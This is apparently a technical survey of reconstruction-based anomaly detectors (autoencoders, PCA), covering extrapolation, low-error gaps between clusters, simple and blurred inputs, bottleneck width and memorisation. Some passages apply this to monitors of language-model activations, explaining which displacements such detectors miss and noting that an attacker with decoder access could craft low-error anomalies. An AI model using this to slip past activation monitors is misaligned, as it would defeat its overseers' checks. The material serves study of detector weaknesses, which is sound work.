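The curves found so far lie inside flat subspaces of a few dimensions, as Engels and colleagues point out for their circles. Some tasks require only the subspace, without knowing which of its points occur in benign text. Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count from the activations with a linear formula that explained 98.5% of its variance, and they changed where the model broke the line by altering only the part of the activation in a six-dimensional subspace. Near the end of the network, a single flat boundary predicted whether a line break came next with an AUROC of 0.91.

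A flat subspace is also enough to detect an anomaly that leaves it. If the circle lies in three-dimensional space, the point (1, 0, 0.5) is directly above a benign point. PCA with two components gives it an error of 0.25, the same as the ideal detector. Curvature therefore matters little for random displacements of an activation, which lie almost entirely outside any small subspace.

Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch. If the benign points covered only 20° of the circle, one principal component would reproduce them with a mean squared error of about 0.00002, compared with 0.5 for the full circle. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 would add about twenty times as much error as the arc's curvature. PCA would then also flag the point at the centre, which would have an error of about 0.99.

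## Low error far from the training data

A nonlinear autoencoder can, in principle, reproduce the benign data and nothing else. The network for the three-sensor machine did this, because it could output only the cross of benign readings. But that network was calculated rather than trained, and training does not favour it over one that reproduces the cross equally well and also reproduces much of the space around it. Trained autoencoders often reproduce inputs that look nothing like their training data, which researchers call over-generalisation. This can happen beyond the edge of the benign data, where the network extrapolates, or in the gaps between benign groups, where it interpolates.

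### Beyond the edge of the data

A ReLU network computes a linear map plus a constant wherever none of its units switches between zero and a positive output. It can follow a curve only because different units switch on and off along it. The network has finitely many units, so an input moving away from the data in a fixed direction eventually passes the last switch. Beyond that point the network computes a single linear map plus a constant, however complicated it is among the benign data.

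Write the moving input as x₀ + tu, where u is a direction of length 1 and t is the distance travelled. Past the last switch, every further unit of distance changes the output by Mu, where M is the matrix of the linear map that applies there. The reconstruction error is then

s(x₀ + tu) = ‖e₀ + t(u − Mu)‖²

where e₀ does not depend on t. If Mu = u, the error stays the same however far the input goes, which is the blind spot of PCA again. If Mu and u differ, the error eventually grows with the square of the distance, but a small mismatch takes a long way to show. If the output falls behind the input by 1% of the distance travelled and e₀ is zero, the error after 10 units is still only 0.01.

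The output depends on a code of d numbers, so the directions u for which Mu = u lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions. As with PCA, a displacement in a random direction will almost always change the error.

For the pair of sensors from the linear case, suppose the encoder computes c = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 10) and the decoder outputs (c − 10, c − 10). The benign readings lie between about −3 and 3, so the unit is on for all of them and the network gives the same output as PCA. It also returns (100, 100) unchanged. In the opposite direction the unit switches off at (−10, −10), so the network turns (−100, −100) into (−10, −10), with a squared error of 16,200. This detector would therefore miss an anomaly in one direction and easily catch its mirror image, although nothing in the training data distinguishes the two.

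Bouman and Heskes give a similar example and then examine trained networks. They generated two-dimensional datasets with 100 points per group, trained a small autoencoder with a one-number code on each, and mapped the error over the surrounding plane. With ReLU units and a single normally distributed group, they found a region of nearly perfect reconstruction (mean squared error below 0.1) well outside the data. Errors there were lower than in much of the area where the benign points lay. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched exactly, but some errors were still too low for points there to be flagged as anomalies. The low-error regions were larger still for points scattered around a parabola, and they also appeared with a bigger network that followed the bend more closely.

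Sigmoid units behave differently because their output levels off at 0 and 1. A decoder whose last hidden layer is sigmoid can only produce outputs within a bounded region, so an input far enough outside that region must have a large error. In Bouman and Heskes's map for a single group, the low-error area of the sigmoid network ended roughly where the data did. With two groups, a strip of low error ran through the gap between them, at right angles to the line joining their centres. Many benign points had higher errors than points in this strip.

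Bouman and Heskes classify these units by smoothness, since ReLU has a corner and the sigmoid does not. Boundedness seems more likely to explain how the networks behave far from the training data. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, but it is almost linear for large inputs, so a softplus network should extrapolate much as a ReLU network does. Deep networks of bounded units are hard to train, however, because the gradient of a unit such as the sigmoid nearly vanishes where the function levels off.

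Bounded inputs also limit extrapolation, because no image can be arbitrarily far from the data. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between two 784-pixel images is at most 28. For images, low error in the gaps between benign groups is probably a bigger problem than low error far from the data.

### Between two groups

We can calculate the error in such a gap exactly for a denoising autoencoder, which receives a benign example plus random noise and learns to output the clean example. If the benign data have density p and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction, the noisy inputs have density p_σ, a smoothed version of p.

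1. For a noisy input y, the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean examples that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. Call it r(y) = E[x | y].
2. Differentiating the density of the noise with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Averaging over the clean examples x gives ∇p_σ(y) = p_σ(y) · (r(y) − y)/σ².
3. Dividing by p_σ(y) and rearranging gives r(y) − y = σ²∇log p_σ(y).

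The left-hand side is the correction the network makes to its input. It is proportional to the gradient of the log of the smoothed density, so it points towards more probable inputs. Yoon and colleagues credit this link between denoising and density to Alain and Bengio's *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution* (2014).

The reconstruction error of y is the squared length of the correction, σ⁴‖∇log p_σ(y)‖². It depends on how steeply the log density changes at y, not on how low the density is. The slope is zero at a peak, where benign inputs are most common, and also at the lowest point between two peaks.

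Suppose the data are single numbers from two equally common groups, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. If σ is small enough that the smoothing hardly matters, the correction at y is σ²(3 tanh(3y) − y).

| Input y | Density, relative to the peaks | Correction ÷ σ² | Error ÷ σ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the groups | 2.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 2.2 | 4.9 |
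| 3, a benign centre | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 61% | −1 | 1 |
| 5.4 | 5.6% | −2.4 | 5.8 |

At 0 the pulls towards the two groups cancel, so this rare input gets the same score as the centre of a group. An imperfect denoiser has the same problem if it is continuous and moves inputs on each side of the gap towards the nearer group. Its correction then changes sign across the gap, so it must be zero somewhere in between.

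The error rises quickly away from the midpoint, but between the two centres it never exceeds about 5.0σ⁴. A threshold that flags 1% of benign inputs lies at about 5.4σ⁴, so the detector flags nothing in the gap. It does flag the input 5.4, where the density is more than twice as high as at 0.

The detector does better when the groups are further apart. With centres at −5 and 5, it flags everything between −2.4 and 2.4 except a strip from −0.12 to 0.12, where the density is less than a hundred-thousandth of its value at the peaks.

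The formula describes an ideal denoiser, which real ones can approach only where they have had training inputs. If the noise is small compared with the gap, hardly any noisy examples land near the middle, so the network's output there is largely arbitrary. Yoon and colleagues note that denoising autoencoders can treat such areas as probable, because their noisy inputs all lie close to training examples.

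An ordinary autoencoder trains without noise, so the formula does not apply to it, but it can reproduce inputs in the gap for a simpler reason. If the code is one number and two groups occupy different intervals of it, the continuous decoder maps the codes in between to an unbroken path from one group to the other. The whole path belongs to the learned range. Yoon and colleagues trained such a network on two separate clusters in the plane, and points midway between them had smaller errors than some of the benign points. They also found low errors between clusters when they trained an ordinary autoencoder on eight clusters.

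### Images built from the code

Bouman and Heskes looked for similar regions in a convolutional autoencoder trained on images, a network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. They gave it a code of only two numbers, far too few for it to learn the identity function, so copying could not explain a low error on an anomaly. A code this short is also easy to search.

1. Train the network on a few of the MNIST digits.
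2. Lay a grid over the plane of possible codes and decode each grid point into an image.
3. Pass that image through the whole autoencoder and record its error.
4. Look for low errors at codes where there are few or no training examples.

They found such a region around the code (−4.2, −5.2) when the benign digits were 4, 5 and 7. The image decoded from that point shared strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest training error was 8.47, so it scored as more normal than every training image. The pixels lie between 0 and 1, so these errors are presumably summed over the image, not averaged.

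With 0 and 1 as the benign digits, the code space had a very small low-error region where the two classes met. The image with the lowest error in this region was a mixture of a 0 and a 1, with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 for the training images. Benign digits with codes near this region had much larger errors, which suggests that the network was not using this part of the code space for them.

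A low error away from the training examples is sometimes correct. Bouman and Heskes found another low-error region with few training images at the edge of the 1s. It decoded to a 1 drawn at an unusual slant, which most people would still accept as a 1, so flagging it would be a false alarm. The decoder's smoothness lets it produce both rare but legitimate handwriting and blends of 0 and 1, and the training loss does not favour either.

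Bouman and Heskes tried several sets of benign digits and several random seeds, which fix the network's initial weights, and in some runs they could not easily find a bad region. In others, a region vanished after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and came back after the next. So an engineer who finds no bad region in a network cannot assume that the same design will be safe when trained again, or even after another epoch.

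They still recommend searching for such images before relying on a detector. For a longer code, where a grid would need far too many points, they propose starting from a code and repeatedly adjusting it to lower the error of the decoded image. They did not test this method. It would also need a way to tell a harmful result from a slanted 1, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve.

### Real digits with low errors

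A good objection to these experiments is that every image in them came from the decoder and so was already in the learned range. To reproduce it, the encoder only had to return a code close to the one that had produced it. A handwritten digit has many small details that two numbers cannot describe, so no code will reproduce it exactly. The gap between 0.014 and 8.47 is partly due to those details. The experiments prove that anomalies with tiny errors exist and that an attacker with access to the decoder could make one, but not that anyone would come across one in practice.

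Real digits are a better test. Yamaç and colleagues also used 4, 5 and 7 as the benign digits, with a larger autoencoder that had a nine-number code and a second autoencoder nested inside it. They set the threshold at about the 97% quantile for 435 benign images held out of training, and averaged the results over 12 runs. Yoon and colleagues left out one digit at a time, trained an ordinary autoencoder on the other nine and measured how well its errors separated the missing digit from those nine.

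| Digit | Share flagged when 4, 5 and 7 are benign (Yamaç and colleagues) | AUROC when the other nine are benign (Yoon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 0.819 |
| 1 | 12.3% | 0.131 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.843 |
| 3 | 82.7% | 0.734 |
| 4 | 1.7% (false alarms) | 0.661 |
| 5 | 5.0% (false alarms) | 0.755 |
| 6 | 58.1% | 0.844 |
| 7 | 2.3% (false alarms) | 0.542 |
| 8 | 87.6% | 0.902 |
| 9 | 10.1% | 0.537 |

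The detector of Yamaç and colleagues caught nearly all the 0s and 2s but missed almost 90% of the 1s and 9s. These were ordinary handwritten digits, not inputs chosen for their low error. In the leave-one-out test, the AUROC for 1 was 0.131, which is worse than chance. A random 1, a digit the network had never trained on, had a lower error than a random benign digit 87% of the time.

This partly answers the objection, because real anomalies can have errors as low as those of benign data without being produced by a decoder. However, Yamaç and colleagues used a different network from the two-number one. About 88% of their 1s had errors below the threshold, but the errors for 1s were not hundreds of times smaller than the benign ones. The extreme ratios in the earlier experiment were still found only in constructed images.

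The two teams explain the low error for 1s and 9s differently. According to Yoon and colleagues, nine kinds of digit may contain all the parts needed to draw the tenth, and a 4 laid over a 7 looks something like a 9. Yamaç and colleagues say the 1 lies inside the join of the benign digits, the flat space of their combinations. They treat the 9 separately because it is so close to the benign digits in pixel distance that a detector based on that distance can hardly tell them apart. The error for 1s may also be low because a 1 contains less ink than any other digit, which leaves less for the network to get wrong.

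An average over many anomalies can hide failures like these. When Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the two-number network and tested it on the other seven digits together, its AUROC was 0.866, which looks respectable. The AUROC also depends heavily on which digits are benign. An ordinary autoencoder with a nine-number code and no nested stage reached 0.910 when 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 were benign, but only 0.704 when 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 were benign and 1 was among the anomalies.

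The overall AUROC of these ordinary networks varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.016 or less. The results for a single kind of anomaly varied far more. In the 12 runs behind the table, the share of 1s flagged averaged 12.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. Longer training does not seem to help. When Yoon and colleagues held out the 9s and trained an ordinary autoencoder, its AUROC was 0.581 after 10 epochs and 0.537 after 200.

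### Why simple inputs are easy to copy

An autoencoder trained on photographs will usually reconstruct a uniform grey rectangle more accurately than a photograph of a horse, even though the rectangle looks nothing like a photograph. PCA shows why. It keeps the directions with the most variance, which in photographs are smooth patterns of light and dark because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. It drops the directions that contain most of the fine detail, such as fur or leaves, so its reconstruction error is largely a measure of how much fine detail an image contains. Blurring an image shrinks its coordinates along the dropped directions, and halving them all cuts the squared error to a quarter. A uniform image has almost no fine detail, so its error is very low.

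Similarly, a nonlinear autoencoder with a small code can reduce its average error most by reconstructing broad shapes accurately, and its code is too small to store most of the detail. Its error for a benign photograph is therefore mostly lost detail, so an anomaly with strange contents but little detail can easily have a lower error.

Yoon and colleagues tested autoencoders trained on two collections of small photographs, using anomalies from other sources. One collection, CIFAR-10, shows animals and vehicles. The other, a version of ImageNet, covers a much wider range of objects.

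| Anomalies | AUROC, trained on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grey images | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.175 | 0.102 |
| Photographs of faces | 0.655 | 0.325 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.650 | 0.915 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The grey images had lower errors than benign photographs more than 99% of the time. Images of house numbers, which are mostly a few plain shapes on a plain background, also scored as more normal than the benign data. The detectors perfectly identified random noise, which consists entirely of fine detail, so testing only on noise would not reveal these failures.

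What counts as simple depends on the training data. When the benign images were MNIST digits, which are very plain, the AUROC for uniform grey images was 0.934. Fragments of digits were much harder to detect, with an AUROC of 0.523.

Some normalised probability models share this bias. Their total probability is fixed, but they can still give too much of it to simple images. Yoon and colleagues trained one such model, PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, on CIFAR-10 and used low probability as the anomaly score. Its AUROC was 0.000 for grey images and 0.074 for house numbers. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions built into a model's architecture, and note that some other normalised models do better.

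Since these anomalies have unusually low errors, an engineer might try flagging inputs with very low errors as well as very high ones. This would catch most of the uniform grey images, because hardly any benign photograph has such a small error. It would work less well for the house numbers, whose errors overlap more with those of benign photographs. It would also miss any anomaly with strange contents but an ordinary amount of detail, since its error would fall in the middle of the range.

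Blur allows a more controlled test, because the sharp and blurred images can show the same scene. Yamaç and colleagues passed 200 video frames at five levels of blur through a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to its codes during training and keeps them close to a standard distribution. They measured accuracy in decibels, where an increase of 10 means the mean squared error is ten times smaller.

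| Frames | Reconstruction accuracy (dB) | AUROC against the sharp frames |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 27.59 | – |
| Blur 0.2 | 29.11 | 0.355 |
| Blur 0.4 | 30.84 | 0.217 |
| Blur 0.6 | 32.85 | 0.111 |
| Blur 0.8 | 35.22 | 0.053 |
| Blur 1.0 | 37.01 | 0.035 |

The network copied frames more accurately the more blurred they were. At the strongest blur, the error was about a ninth of the error on sharp frames, so the detector ranked nearly every blurred frame as more normal than a sharp one.

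Yamaç and colleagues took this network ready-made from the image generator Stable Diffusion and did not train it on their own benign images. The test therefore shows that a general-purpose autoencoder is biased towards smooth images, but it does not measure how a detector trained only on sharp frames would behave. They also trained an ordinary autoencoder on sharp photographs, but its code was three quarters as long as its input, so it could copy almost anything. Its reconstruction accuracy was 63.04 dB on the sharp frames and 62.72 dB on the most blurred ones, and its AUROC was 0.572.

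The Stable Diffusion network did much better when the damage added detail. Its AUROC was 0.998 for photographs with added noise and between 0.72 and 0.91 on five sets of rainy scenes. The rain tests are less controlled than the blur tests because they compare rainy pictures with clean pictures of other scenes. Across all 16 tests of noise, blur, rain and underwater haze, the AUROC ranged from 0.035 to 0.998, so the average of 0.452 does not mean that the detector was guessing throughout.

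## The width of the bottleneck

If an autoencoder reconstructs blurred photographs almost as well as sharp ones, an obvious remedy is to narrow its bottleneck. Researchers disagree about how much this helps, and some have found that autoencoders without any bottleneck detect anomalies better.

### A copy that training may not find

If the code has as many numbers as the input, it is easy to construct an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error on every input. A linear encoder can multiply the input by any invertible matrix, and the decoder can multiply the code by the inverse. A ReLU network can do the same for inputs of bounded size by adding a constant large enough to keep every unit active and subtracting it at the end.

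Training may stop well short of this solution. For example, a single layer of weights W can start at zero and learn by gradient descent to reproduce the two sensor readings, whose variance is 4 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it. Each step multiplies the difference between input and output in a given direction by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the variance in that direction. With η = 0.05, the factor is 0.6 along the diagonal and 0.999 across it.

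After 20 steps, the network reproduces the diagonal almost perfectly but only 2% of any disagreement between the sensors. The pair (1, −1) has an error of 1.92, close to the 2 that PCA gives it, although this network has no bottleneck. After 5,000 steps, the pair's error is only 0.00009. But the average benign error has shrunk by the same factor and is still about 200 times smaller than the pair's. The detector works as well as before because detection depends on how an anomaly's error compares with benign errors.

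Larger networks also do not always learn to copy their input. *Walking the Tightrope* (2019) describes convolutional autoencoders whose code has as many values as the image has pixels. Their error on new images did not fall to zero on any of the datasets, as it would have if they had learned to copy.

### The "identical shortcut"

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) argues that copying does happen and that it explains why detectors fail. The researchers trained one detector for all 15 kinds of industrial products and materials in MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs, some of which show defects. A ready-made image network turned each photograph into a grid of feature vectors, which three different networks learned to reconstruct. As training continued, the benign error kept shrinking, but the AUROC peaked and then fell sharply. Pictures rendered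 from the reconstructions still contained the defects. The paper concludes that the networks had learned an "identical shortcut", returning any input more or less unchanged.

The supporting example is a one-layer network with a square weight matrix. Training can move the matrix towards the identity and the bias towards zero, so that the network copies anomalies as well as normal data. This network has no bottleneck, and the example shows only that copying is possible.

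When You and colleagues trained a separate fully connected network for each kind of product, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell. They think that 15 kinds are so hard to model together that copying the input becomes easier. A less extreme explanation also fits the result. A network that can reconstruct 15 kinds of surface has more parts to combine, and a scratch on one product may look like the normal grain of another. Such a network would reproduce many defects without copying arbitrary inputs, much as the digit autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues reproduced letters but not a shirt. Testing the networks on inputs unlike any industrial product would help distinguish the two explanations.

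Recent papers still use the shortcut explanation. *SwinAD* (2026) reports that a reconstruction network tends to learn a near-identity map unless training randomly suppresses some of its values, and *BoRAD* (2026) attributes an "Identity Shortcut" to excess capacity.

### What a narrow code rules out

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, call the shortcut claim erroneous because it ignores the code dimension. In Proposition 1, they state that the autoencoder cannot learn the identity map if the code dimension d is less than D/2, where D is the number of features in the layer just before the code.

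1. Later layers cannot restore information that the code has lost, so it is enough to study the layers on either side of the code.
2. If these layers are linear, with weights W₁ and W₂, an exact copy requires W₁W₂ = I, the D × D identity matrix.
3. This amounts to D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights. If d < D/2, there are more equations than unknowns, so there is no solution.

The last step is not valid in general, because a system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution. The conclusion is still true, but it follows from rank. The product W₁W₂ has rank at most d, while the identity has rank D, so a copy is impossible for any d below D, not just for d below D/2. *ShortcutBreaker* (2025) uses this rank argument.

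The linear proof does not apply to the networks that Cai and colleagues trained, because they have ReLU units after these layers. But the same result follows from continuity. No continuous encoder and decoder can copy every input in a D-dimensional region through fewer than D numbers, just as a continuous code of one number cannot represent a circle. These networks could not have copied every image, however wide the code was, because they reduced 4,096 pixels to 1,024 features before the code. On chest X-rays, widening the code beyond 512 dimensions did not lower the errors further, and abnormal images still had larger errors than healthy ones.

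A narrow bottleneck only prevents the network from copying every input perfectly, and a detector can fail without doing that. PCA has a bottleneck and still returns (100, 100) unchanged. Bouman and Heskes found their mixture of a 0 and a 1 in a network with a two-number code, which is far too narrow to copy every input. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that autoencoders with narrow codes reconstruct some abnormal regions, and attributed this to the network's ability to generalise.

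So the proof rules out an exact copy of every input for networks that have a bottleneck. It does not apply to the square matrix of You and colleagues, and it has little bearing on the detector they later built, which reduces 272 feature channels to 256. A linear map of that width cannot copy everything, but it can keep 94% of the squared length of a random displacement, which would make it nearly as bad as the identity map at detecting anomalies.

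### Very short codes on medical images

Cai and colleagues treat an abnormal scan as a healthy scan plus a lesion, and argue that the ideal code contains all the information in the healthy scan and none about the lesion. Training favours codes that retain healthy information but does not penalise extra information, so they recommend limiting the code's information content to what healthy scans require. In practice they reduce the code's dimension, which is a rough substitute because even a single real number can in principle store a great deal of information.

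They trained the same network with eight code dimensions on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain MRI scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021). These are the AUROCs:

| Code dimension | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.490 | 0.868 | 0.813 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | **0.871** | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | **0.826** |
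| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 4 | **0.729** | **0.613** | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Reducing the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC by more than 0.12 on both sets of X-rays. All the code sizes in the table are far below half of 1,024, so Proposition 1 rules out the identity for every one of them and cannot explain why their results differ. The gain must come from reproducing fewer anomalies, or from reproducing them less well relative to healthy scans.

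Cai and colleagues report that a plain autoencoder with the best code dimension beats three more complex designs on all four datasets. But they chose that dimension using test results and left the other designs at 16. With every model at 16, the plain autoencoder still had the highest AUROC on the two MRI sets, but an autoencoder with a memory of benign patterns did slightly better on both X-ray sets. A variational autoencoder also located the tumours in BraTS2021 better than the plain one, with a pixel-level average precision of 0.440 against 0.332.

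Careful tuning of simple models still matters. In a later benchmark, *MedIAnomaly*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained an AUROC of 0.964 from a plain autoencoder on a set of retinal scans, where earlier work had reported 0.830 for the same type of model. They think this suggests that the dataset is too easy, and they still consider the reconstruction of unseen anomalies an unsolved problem.

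### Autoencoders without a bottleneck

Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as wide as the input, adding skip connections (links from the encoder to the decoder that bypass the code), or both. Their best result on CIFAR-10 photographs, with house numbers as the anomalies, came from an ensemble, which averages the errors of several networks. Its AUROC is 0.857 in the abstract but 0.849 in the results table. The best model with a bottleneck reached 0.696.

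The ensembles' results for each design show where the gain came from:

| Design | Photographs vs house numbers | Clothing vs digits | Eight tabular datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow code | 0.696 | 0.985 | 0.857 |
| Narrow code, skip connections | 0.849 | 0.920 | 0.886 |
| Wide code | 0.699 | 0.977 | 0.850 |
| Wide code, skip connections | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.860 |

Skip connections produced almost all of the improvement on photographs, but they made detection worse when the benign images were clothing. Widening the code alone changed very little. This is unsurprising for the images, because the encoder has a layer of 100 units just before the code, and that layer remained a bottleneck however wide the code was.

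The tabular networks are a better test because their hidden layers are four times as wide as the input. Widening the code did little harm in these networks. However, as Yong and Brintrup describe them, they standardise the values in each layer and have no bias terms. Without skip connections, doubling every number in an input therefore leaves the output unchanged, so the network cannot learn to copy its input exactly at any width. Yong and Brintrup instead suggest that nonlinearity, training in small batches, the optimiser and a preference for small weights keep the network away from the identity. They acknowledge that they cannot prove it never learns the identity.

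Yong and Brintrup's results show that an autoencoder does not need a bottleneck to be useful as a detector. Their results do not conflict with the medical results, because they did not try codes of 4 or 32 numbers, and their narrowest code for photographs had about 307. Other design choices may matter more than width. Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.175 on the same photographs and house numbers, far below any of the ensembles.

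### Counting the spare directions

A bottleneck can remove most of the input's dimensions and still leave many more than the benign data use. Suppose a language model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, the benign ones lie near a 20-dimensional manifold, and the code has 256 dimensions. For simplicity, assume that the manifold is flat and the learned range is a flat subspace that contains it.

The range then keeps 256/4,096, or about 6%, of the squared length of a random displacement, and the other 94% goes into the reconstruction error. This makes the detector look more selective than it is, because the range also has 236 directions that the benign manifold does not need, and a displacement along any of them adds nothing to the error.

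To compare this with a threshold, add benign noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of the 4,076 directions outside the manifold, and displace an activation by a distance of 3. The expected errors are:

| Displacement | Code of 256 | Code of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Random direction | 46.8 | 49.7 |
| A spare direction of the wider code | 38.4 | 49.8 |
| Along the benign manifold | 38.4 | 40.8 |
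| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 40.4 | 42.9 |

Both detectors catch the random displacement easily, so a test with random noise would not show the advantage of the narrower code. Only the detector with the narrower code catches a displacement in a spare direction. Neither catches an activation that has moved along the manifold, even if it has left the region where benign activations occur.

Real anomalies may well tend to lie along the extra code dimensions. Training uses these dimensions to encode whatever reduces the benign error most, such as uncommon but legitimate variation, and an unusual prompt may shift the activations in the same directions.

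A nonlinear autoencoder could have as many as 236 spare directions, but the decoder might ignore most of them, or bend its range so that they are harmless in some places and not in others. A 20-dimensional manifold may also need a code of more than 20 numbers, just as a circle is one-dimensional but takes two numbers to encode continuously. The figure of 20 is an assumption, because estimates of intrinsic dimension are too unreliable to supply it.

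### A code that is too narrow

On the Brain Tumor scans, reducing the code from 32 numbers to 1 lowered the AUROC from 0.871 to 0.366. Cai and colleagues explain that brain scans vary more than chest X-rays, partly because the slices come from different heights in the head. A code of one number cannot capture this variation, so healthy scans also get large errors, often larger than those of scans with tumours.

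When the benign data form several groups, a narrow code can also lead to the meet preference described earlier. Yamaç and colleagues prove that, for M equally common groups whose directions are all perpendicular, the best linear code keeps the shared directions first if the variance along each exceeds 1/M of the variance along a group's own directions. The preference therefore strengthens as M grows.

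In the earlier example of ten groups, a linear autoencoder with a code of one number had an average benign error of 4. Each additional number reduces the average error by 0.4, so it reaches zero at 11 numbers, although two are enough to describe any input whose group is known. But at 11 the learned range is the whole join, which includes blends of the groups, so no width gives a linear autoencoder both accurate benign reconstructions and large errors for blends.

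When groups differ in size, a narrow code is unfair as well as inaccurate. If one group supplies 1% of the benign data and has a variance of 4 along a direction in which no other group varies, that direction has a variance of only 0.04 over the whole dataset, so PCA will drop it early. Dropping it raises the average benign error by 0.04 but the small group's average error by 4, so that group receives most of the extra false alarms.

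A wider code can improve detection. When Yamaç and colleagues widened the code from 2 numbers to 9, with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as benign data, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.893.

### Choosing the width without anomalies

Engineers usually choose a network's settings by its error on held-out data. This method fails for the code dimension in the linear case, PCA. Adding a component never raises the error of any input, so the held-out benign error never rises, and it reaches zero when the code is as wide as the input. Choosing the width by this error would therefore select the identity map. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) similarly warns that deep detectors can easily have low reconstruction error and still detect anomalies poorly.

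Researchers often avoid the problem by using anomalies to choose settings. Cai and colleagues admit that they chose their best code dimensions from the evaluation results, and call this undesirable. For their standard benchmarks, Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set that contained anomalies to choose which stage of training to keep. The resulting scores show how well a detector can perform when tuned with anomalies, which its eventual users may not have.

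In the medical results, the best code size for one dataset could work much worse on another. A size of 4 was best for both sets of chest X-rays, but on the Brain Tumor scans it gave an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.871 for the best size, 32. On the RSNA X-rays, a size of 32 gave 0.628, compared with 0.729 for a size of 4.

Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, predict good settings for a new dataset from results on older datasets with labelled anomalies. This works only to the extent that the new task resembles the old ones. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the code's size can be predicted before training from only the images and a limit on the reconstruction error. According to the paper, PCA on whole images can severely underestimate the size, because a convolutional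 code repeats a local description at many positions. A code of the predicted size should be wide enough to reconstruct benign images accurately, but that does not guarantee large errors on anomalies.

An engineer with only benign data can detect a code that is too narrow by comparing held-out errors across the benign groups and looking for a group with much larger errors than the rest. Benign errors can't be used in this way to detect a code that is too wide.

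## Memorisation in overparameterised autoencoders

An autoencoder is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. Many different networks then reach zero training error, but they may reconstruct new inputs in opposite ways. Training often produces one that pulls inputs towards individual training examples, a tendency called memorisation. A network that memorises in this way can still reproduce anomalies well.

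### A projection onto the training examples

The network for the two sensors was linear, had no bottleneck and started with all its weights at zero. It learned fastest along the directions with the most variance. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the weights of such a network after any number of training steps.

Let the network's output be Ax, where A is the weight matrix. Let γ be the step size and S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where the xᵢ are the training examples. After t steps of gradient descent from A = 0, A = I − (I − γS)ᵗ. Within the span of the examples (the set of all their weighted sums), the network gradually learns to copy its input. Along any direction perpendicular to every example, S is zero, so A never changes.

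After training, A projects each input onto the span of the training examples. A is the minimum-norm fit, meaning it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the matrices that reproduce the examples exactly.

In 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 linearly independent examples span a 1,000-dimensional subspace. The network keeps about 24% of the squared length of a random vector, and the other 76% becomes reconstruction error. With 4,096 linearly independent examples, the span is the whole space, so the network becomes the identity and every input has zero error.

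Benign errors depend on the number of examples too. Suppose benign activations have a variance of 4 along each of 20 directions and 0.01 along each of the other 4,076, and use the same step size as in the two-sensor example. The average errors are approximately:

| Training examples | Steps | Error of training examples | Error of new benign inputs | Added by a random displacement of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
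| 1,000 | 20 | 33 | 40 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | Until convergence | 0 | 32 | 6.8 |
| 4,096 | 20 | 38 | 39 | 8.6 |
| 4,096 | Until convergence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 examples and full training, a threshold set from the training errors would be zero and would flag every new benign input. A threshold set from held-out examples would still detect the random displacement, because benign errors vary by only about 0.8 around their average of 32.

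Practical training would not reach the limit in the last row, because some directions have hardly any variance in a sample of exactly 4,096 examples. With twice as many examples, the network would get close to the identity within tens of thousands of steps.

### Training examples as attractors

Besides projecting inputs, a nonlinear autoencoder can make training examples attractors. A training example with zero reconstruction error is a fixed point, because the network returns it unchanged. It is also an attractor if, starting from any input close enough to it, repeatedly feeding the network's output back in as input leads to that example.

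The Jacobian determines which fixed points are attractors. It is the matrix J that describes how small changes in the input change the output, so f(x + δ) ≈ x + Jδ near a fixed point x of the network f. If all eigenvalues of J are below 1 in absolute value, x is an attractor, because repeated passes through f shrink any small displacement δ towards zero. If any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value, x is not an attractor.

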